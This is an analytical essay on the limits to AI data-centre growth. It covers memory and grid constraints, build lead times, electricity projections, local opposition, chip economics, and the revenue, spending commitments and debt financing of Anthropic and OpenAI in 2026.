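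Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that the supply of high-bandwidth memory allows at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. If data centres still make up three quarters of the Texas queue, as they did in late 2024, they account for about 170 gigawatts. Filling them with AI servers would take the world's entire output for almost seven years at that rate, so most of these projects can't open soon, however quickly Texas connects them.

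*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) instead describes power grids as the real bottleneck. Memory limits how many AI servers the world can add in a year, while power determines which sites can run them. A company with chips but no grid connection can't use them, even if another company has empty buildings and no chips.

Power will probably become the main limit worldwide once the new memory factories open. A chip factory takes about two years to build, but a grid connection can take five to ten.

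### The arithmetic of delay

If the need for computing power grows g-fold a year and a site takes L years to build, then:

need at opening = need at ordering × g^L

If demand for computing power grows 3.4-fold a year, it will be about 12 times as high when a site opens as it was when the company ordered the site two years earlier. The table shows how quickly this multiple rises.

| Yearly growth | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
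|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 3.4-fold | 3.4 | 12 | 450 |
| 4.6-fold | 4.6 | 21 | 2,100 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |

Nobody can plan for the largest numbers in the five-year column. Either growth will slow long before then, or a severe shortage will raise prices so much that people use less.

A company whose computing grows 3.4-fold a year has about 12 times as much after two years, but it doesn't need 12 times as many buildings, because chips also improve. The IEA estimates that computing per watt rises 30–40% a year. At 40%, the company would need about six times as much power after two years, or (3.4/1.4)².

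The delay also magnifies forecasting errors. Suppose a company expects demand to grow 3.4-fold a year and orders 12 times its current capacity, to be ready in two years. If demand grows only 2.4-fold a year, the company will need about six times its current capacity, and half of the new capacity will sit idle. If demand grows 4.4-fold a year, the company will need 19 times its current capacity and will be able to serve only 60% of demand. With a five-year wait, expecting 3.4-fold growth and getting 2.4-fold would leave more than 80% of the capacity idle.

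Another reason shortages can lead to overbuilding is that new sites take a couple of years to open. When chips are scarce and rents are high, many companies order sites at once. The shortage continues while those sites are being built, so companies order still more. When the sites start opening together, there are too many, even though each company's decision may have been sensible. The IEA describes something like this in the turbine market, where buyers are rushing to reserve turbines because they fear longer waits.

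Companies can cancel some of these plans or hand them to other companies. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Epoch AI's site data now list an Abilene expansion with Microsoft as both owner and user, and a projected opening in September 2027. Another company can therefore use a site that the first no longer wants, unless demand falls for everyone.

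### Why the largest sites keep getting larger

Long lead times haven't stopped rapid growth. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest site had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s then and 760,000 in late May 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found slower growth, with the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubling every nine months.

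Data centre capacity can grow quickly even though each site takes about two years to build, because companies don't wait for one site to open before starting the next. If they start a larger site every few months, the sites will also open a few months apart. The delay matters most when demand changes unexpectedly, since the sites that will open next year are already under construction.

Better chips account for part of the increase. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, while computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year. This implies that computing per watt at the largest sites improves about 1.4-fold a year, which agrees with the IEA's figure.

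The record shows what is possible rather than what is typical, because the largest sites belong to companies that can pay for the best locations and order equipment early. Planned sites also fall behind the record's trend of doubling every seven months. In the plans that Epoch AI had documented by June 2026, Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, reaches 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no site passes it until October 2027, when one reaches 2 million. If the trend continued, the record would be almost 5 million by then. Companies may have announced larger or faster projects since, but they have little time left to build them by October 2027.

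### How much electricity data centres will use

In its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, the IEA projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so this implies growth of about 16% a year. In April the IEA had expected 950 terawatt-hours.

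Much of the increase could come from 93 large "AI factories", which Morales reports have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) compares this to Britain's peak demand. If these sites drew 75% of their capacity on average, they would use about 330 terawatt-hours a year, nearly two thirds of the projected rise. Eastmoney also reports that in some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would together need more power than current peak demand.

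Growth of 16% a year looks slow compared with the growth in tokens and chips, partly because the total includes ordinary data centres, which grow slowly, and partly because chips are doing more with each watt. In its April projection, the IEA expected electricity use at AI-focused data centres to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 terawatt-hours.

The April projection also assumed that yearly shipments of AI chips would grow only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or about 17% a year, which would be a sharp slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in a single quarter of 2026. One supplier's quarter is weak evidence about the next four years, but the IEA's projection could easily be too low if memory and power become easier to get. The IEA itself considers the period after 2030 more uncertain.

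The IEA calculates that 10 billion chatbot queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centres use now. Agents could use much more, because one task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Companies must be planning their new capacity mainly for agents, training, video and other heavy work, but the IEA notes that none of the companies that publish their energy use per query has said how it will divide that capacity among these uses.

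*CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for large data centres in the US by 2030, and coal to supply almost half for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewables would supply around 70%. Emissions would rise by 70% while electricity use doubled, so each unit of electricity would cause about 15% less carbon dioxide than now.

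### Local opposition

Even a project with power and chips needs permission to build. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire reports that CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, most of them in small communities. According to Capital B, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

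Opposition blocked or delayed 20 American data centre projects worth an estimated $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the IEA reports. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI plans a site, has banned future data centres, and OpenAI's site in Michigan also faces local resistance, according to Epoch AI.

A ban in one town may only move a project to another, so these votes don't show how much less the industry will build. But a developer that moves may have to apply again for permits and a grid connection. If more communities refuse, developers will have fewer of the well-connected sites that make a two-year build possible.

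The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains that a new data centre can raise electricity prices where supply is already tight, because somebody has to pay for new power stations and lines. Where there is spare supply, a large, steady customer can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more electricity. The effect on household bills also depends on how regulators divide the costs.

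### Generating power on site

Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by building their own gas-fired power station. The largest data centre so far to use one as its main supply is in Tennessee. Its developer installed more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then scaled them back when a 150-megawatt grid connection and batteries were ready.

Matching the grid's reliability is expensive. A gas turbine is available for only 85–95% of the year, so the IEA calculates that a one-gigawatt site needs at least 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines. If the turbines are available 85% of the time, their electricity costs about $180–220 per megawatt-hour. Large industrial customers pay as little as $60 for grid power in some American states.

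For a one-gigawatt site that uses 70% of its capacity on average, the extra electricity cost is roughly $700 million to $1 billion a year. A developer may accept this to open sooner, because building a gigawatt site costs far more, typically $29 billion, Epoch AI (2025) estimates.

A data centre with its own gas turbines may not open sooner, though. New turbines take about five years to arrive, and the plant needs its own permits and enough gas. A failure in a single pipeline could also stop every turbine. The site needs batteries as well, because the turbines can't keep up with sudden changes in the chips' workload. In one case, a group of AI servers went from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, while a typical fast-starting turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output.

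Satellite images show that few of these plans have become power stations. The IEA tracked 50 gigawatts of planned on-site plants and found 5% complete in February 2026, the same share as a year earlier. Another 21% had reached site preparation or had visible structures. The IEA expects on-site gas to cover 6–13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity by 2030, which would help some developers but leave most waiting for a grid connection.

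### Flexible connections and converted factories

A grid has to meet demand at the busiest hour of the year, so it has spare capacity the rest of the time. Under a non-firm connection, a data centre gets power sooner in return for using less when the grid is under strain. The IEA recommends that grid operators consider these connections. If a grid operator asked a site to shut down completely for 50 hours a year, the site would lose only 0.6% of its running time.

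However, those hours may be when customers most want to use their agents. A hot weekday afternoon can strain the grid while office workers are busy. The site could postpone training and batch jobs, move some work to another region or run on batteries, but batteries add to the cost and the chips in other regions may already be in use. Grid operators also have to trust that the site will cut its power use when asked.

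Converting an old factory can save time because it may already have a grid connection. OpenAI's Lordstown site is a former Foxconn plant with a substation, and Epoch AI expects it to draw power from the grid. The supply of such factories is limited, and a substation built for an assembly line may be too small for a large AI site. A grid connection also doesn't guarantee a fast start. Epoch AI's data showed no computing capacity at Lordstown in late February 2026.

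### More work from the same building

Replacing old chips with new ones adds capacity without a new site. In the AgentPerf results described earlier, a GB300 rack served about 24 times as many agents per megawatt as older H200 chips, though with short contexts and Nvidia's own tuning.

Older data centres may not be able to hold racks of new AI servers. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027, when one rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power as 65 households use at their peak. A rack can weigh more than a pickup truck. A building designed for air cooling may need new pipes, power equipment and stronger floors, and the operator can't earn anything from its chips while that work goes on.

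Better cooling can free up power for computers. An older site might use 1.6 watts in total for every watt that reaches the computers, compared with 1.2 at an efficient one. With a 100-megawatt connection, the older site can run 62.5 megawatts of computers and the efficient one 83, a third more. But owners make most of the decisions about cooling when they design the building, and changing it later is difficult and expensive.

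Chips for upgrading old data centres come from the same factories as chips for new ones, so while memory remains scarce, a company that upgrades a site leaves fewer chips for everyone else. Upgrading helps most where power is the limit, because it produces more tokens from the existing grid connection.

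## Whether revenue covers the cost of the data centres

Anthropic charges its customers several times what it costs to serve them, yet it made a small operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's loss was larger than its revenue. Both companies spend heavily on research and training, and Anthropic has promised its suppliers more than it can afford unless its revenue keeps growing.

### The yearly cost of a gigawatt

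Amazon's campus near New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, or $32 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, that is about $6.4 billion per gigawatt each year. Electricity to run one gigawatt all year would add about $530 million, or about 8%, at $60 per megawatt-hour.

Interest can cost more than electricity. An owner who borrowed the $32 billion at 6% and repaid it evenly over five years would pay an average of about $1 billion a year in interest.

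Newer projects seem to cost more per gigawatt. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says a gigawatt of capacity costs up to $50 billion, The Information reports. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, describes $34.5 billion of debt for just over a gigawatt of chips and $15.2 billion for buildings that can hold 1.43 gigawatts. Per gigawatt, the two add up to roughly $45 billion in debt alone. New Carlisle may be cheaper because Amazon fills it with chips it designs itself.

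Assuming a five-year life for everything is a simplification, because a building and its substation can last 20 years or more, while the chips may be uncompetitive much sooner. Chips account for about three quarters of the debt per gigawatt in Anthropic's deals. If New Carlisle has the same split, each gigawatt needs about $24 billion of chips and $8 billion of everything else. The table spreads the $8 billion over 20 years, includes the cost of electricity for the hours the chips are working, and leaves out interest.

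| Chips last | Cost per gigawatt-year of use, chips always busy | Busy 70% of the time | Busy 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $8.9 billion | $12.5 billion | $17.3 billion |
| 5 years | $5.7 billion | $8.0 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 7 years | $4.4 billion | $6.0 billion | $8.2 billion |

The same work costs three times as much on chips that last three years and sit idle half the time as on chips that last five years and are always in use.

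### How long a chip keeps earning

The H100 came out in 2022 and still rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026. With its share of cooling and other equipment, it draws about 1.4 kilowatts, or roughly 8 cents of electricity an hour. The owner therefore has a reason to keep it running even if the rent falls by more than 90%.

The chip may still not earn back its price. Rents in 2026 reflect a shortage, and in a glut customers would leave the oldest chips first. An operator with a limited grid connection might also replace working chips, since a GB300 does about 25 times as much agent work as an H100 for about twice the power.

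The assumed life of the chips also affects reported profit. A company that spreads the cost of $24 billion of chips over six years instead of five reports $800 million more profit a year, even though it has spent the same amount of cash.

### Capital expenditure and revenue

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital goods in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the previous quarter. It projects $770 billion for the whole year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate.

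The gap is smaller than it looks, because the equipment lasts for years and much of it serves other customers or the cloud companies' own products. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel (no relation to the interviewer) estimates that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 is for Anthropic and OpenAI. A third of $770 billion, spread over five years, is about $51 billion a year, less than half of the two developers' revenue.

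But each year's purchases add to the cost. The third of a trillion dollars of spending planned for 2027 would add another $67 billion a year, bringing the total to $118 billion a year. That is more than the two developers' current revenue, even before counting electricity, interest, salaries or any profit for the cloud companies. The estimate is rough because not all of the capital expenditure is for AI.

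### Anthropic's 85% margin

Anthropic's prospectus lets readers separate the profit on serving customers from the whole company's profit. The table covers the first half of 2026. The revenue and operating loss come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and the two largest costs come from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

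| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Cost of serving customers | 2.4 |
| Left after serving customers | 13.9 |
| Research and development | 9.7 |
| Everything else | 4.9 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 |

Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing for research. That figure is probably the whole research budget, including salaries, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a lower figure for all of the company's computing.

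Anthropic kept about 85% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers. The title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* presents this as a rebuttal to people who think AI companies sell tokens at a loss. The figure is slightly overstated because it leaves out the share of sales that goes to cloud companies.

The margin also depends on which chips count as serving customers. Subtracting all $8.9 billion of computing costs from revenue would cut the margin to 45%. Before the public filing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) used computing data to estimate Anthropic's second-quarter margin at about 44%.

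Anthropic could make a large profit if it stopped training new models, but only for a while, because the price of any given level of performance falls quickly and customers would move to better models. Much of the research budget is therefore a cost of staying in business, even though accountants treat it separately from the cost of a token.

### The third quarter of 2026

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
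|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | 19% | −150% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |

The adjusted margins leave out pay in company shares and, for Anthropic, charges for matching its employees' donations. With those included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, because the notes rise in value as the company does.

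Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power that it rented on short contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. If the short contracts cost 50% more, long-term contracts would have saved about $1.7 billion and turned the loss into a profit. Anthropic plans to replace this capacity with its own dedicated infrastructure, but that means committing years in advance to pay for it.

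Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, about 58% of its revenue. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent $433 million in all of 2023.

OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Its adjusted loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, and share-based pay added $2.6 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI's total loss grew, but its loss per dollar of revenue fell. These figures don't show whether the company makes money on inference.

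### The case that revenue will keep up

Dylan Patel argues that the leading developers now earn far more from a chip than it costs them. Per megawatt, he puts the base cost of computing power at $10–15 million and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million. He doesn't say what period these figures cover, but if they are yearly, they would fit the costs above once the price of newer chips, interest and the landlord's profit are included. He says OpenAI lost money serving GPT-4 on older Nvidia chips, but both companies now earn well above cost on their recent models and can therefore outbid everyone else for computing power.

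He also mentioned a belief that OpenAI might become profitable in the third quarter, which proved far too optimistic. A company that earns a high return on the chips that serve customers can still be unprofitable if it spends the money on research.

Optimists can point to the two developers' combined revenue, which grew by about 48% in the third quarter, even though Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Four quarters of 48% growth would multiply combined revenue by 4.8, so the fivefold yearly growth that Li and Bye assumed in their forecast had not yet ended.

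In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's growth slowed because its models had fallen behind OpenAI's in practical use, and expects it to pick up again. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much.

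Developers have also found tenants for many data centres before building them. Anthropic's partners signed leases for the five sites in Epoch AI's case study before construction began. The owners therefore don't have to look for customers when the buildings open, but the tenant still has to sell the tokens.

### The case for a bubble

In an investment bubble, investors pay prices that would make sense only if growth lasted longer than it does. AI could be useful and still be in a bubble if investors have funded more data centres than customers will pay to use.

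Anthropic has long contracts with its suppliers, but its customers are free to leave. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use. As of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which is less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

By contrast, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, almost all on computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports when the payments fall due:

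| Period | Payments due |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion |

The first year's payments slightly exceed Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Payments in the next period average about $116 billion a year. To keep computing costs at 58% of revenue, the company would need to bring in about $200 billion a year, three times its third-quarter pace. The total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

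At recent growth rates, revenue would triple in about a year, so the commitments look affordable unless growth slows abruptly. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks growth could slow that sharply if demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is close to saturation. Few customers have shown that their agents pay for themselves, and many have begun to limit token use.

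Falling prices add to the risk. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. That offset only about a tenth of the growth from higher use, but similar cuts would matter more if use stopped growing.

Investors' expectations go well beyond the commitments. PitchBook calculated that a valuation of $965 billion requires revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, or growth of roughly 50–60% a year from the third quarter's pace. Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5–2 trillion when it went public in November. According to MarketWatch, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes estimated that the company's value would drop from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue didn't keep pace. That 11% drop is small, given that the company could by then owe far more than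 it earns.

In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). When reported figures differ this much, outsiders can easily miscalculate growth.

Some of the demand may come from suppliers investing in their own customers, as Amazon has in Anthropic, but this money can't explain most of the demand for Anthropic's products. Only $5 billion of the $25 billion that Amazon promised in April was due up front, InterCapital reports, while Anthropic took in $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The arrangement is riskier for Amazon, which could lose its investment and one of its largest customers at the same time.

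If there is a crash, the equipment will be worth less than what earlier bubbles left behind. Fibre-optic cables from the telecoms boom of the 1990s were still useful decades later, while most of the money in a data centre goes on chips that may last five years.

### Who lends the money

Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme and concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' growth.

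Lenders led by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it.

| Group of lenders | Amount | Interest rate | If Anthropic stops paying |
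|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Repaid first, with Broadcom's support |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's support |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, without support |

Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees the A1 and A2 loans up to about $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with the whole debt outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion, that money would go to the A1 and A2 lenders. Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would lose everything.

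The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders because they lack Broadcom's guarantee and are repaid later, so the guarantee accounts for only part of the difference.

The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres for Fluidstack, which rents them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Even with this guarantee, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of construction delays. Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer.

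The B loans are good evidence that some investors will lend against Anthropic's own promise to pay. But they make up only 13% of the money for the chips, so the case study mostly shows that investors will lend when a richer company backs the borrower.

That support may be hard to extend. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. At the first deal's price, 20 gigawatts would require about $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share, it would be liable for about $600 billion, and lenders might doubt that it could pay. The plan therefore seems to need other guarantors, or lenders who trust the AI developers themselves.

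An article in The Information argues that capital has already become the main bottleneck, citing a McKinsey projection that meeting demand for data centres could require almost $7 trillion by 2030. Both views could be right, since the leading developers can borrow on terms that smaller companies can't get. Anthropic can also sell shares, and it raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

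### How smaller token budgets would reach lenders and chip makers

If Anthropic's customers had spent 20% less in the third quarter, a cut of about $3.4 billion, the company would still have owed nearly all of its computing costs, and its operating loss would have been about $4 billion instead of $567 million. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, plus the money from its share sale, so it could absorb losses like that for years. OpenAI, which is already losing more than $10 billion a quarter, would need new money from investors much sooner.

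Anthropic could save money most easily by letting its short-term chip rental contracts end. The companies that rent out those chips would lose business first, and their unsold capacity would push down rental prices for everyone.

Chip makers could lose sales even if cloud customers never cut their spending, because chip sales depend on how fast capacity grows. Suppose a cloud company has 10 gigawatts of chips, needs to replace 2 gigawatts a year and plans to add another 10, so it orders 12. If its customers' use then stays flat, it needs only the 2 gigawatts of replacements, and its orders fall by 83%.

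Lenders would be safe for longer, since Anthropic's leases oblige it to keep paying. If Anthropic defaulted, the racks would probably sell for little, because other companies would have spare chips too. Broadcom would have to pay under its guarantee while orders for its chips were falling, and Google could have to cover missed rent while its own cloud business was selling less. The guarantees protect lenders well against one tenant's failure, but much less against a slump that hits the tenant and the guarantor together.
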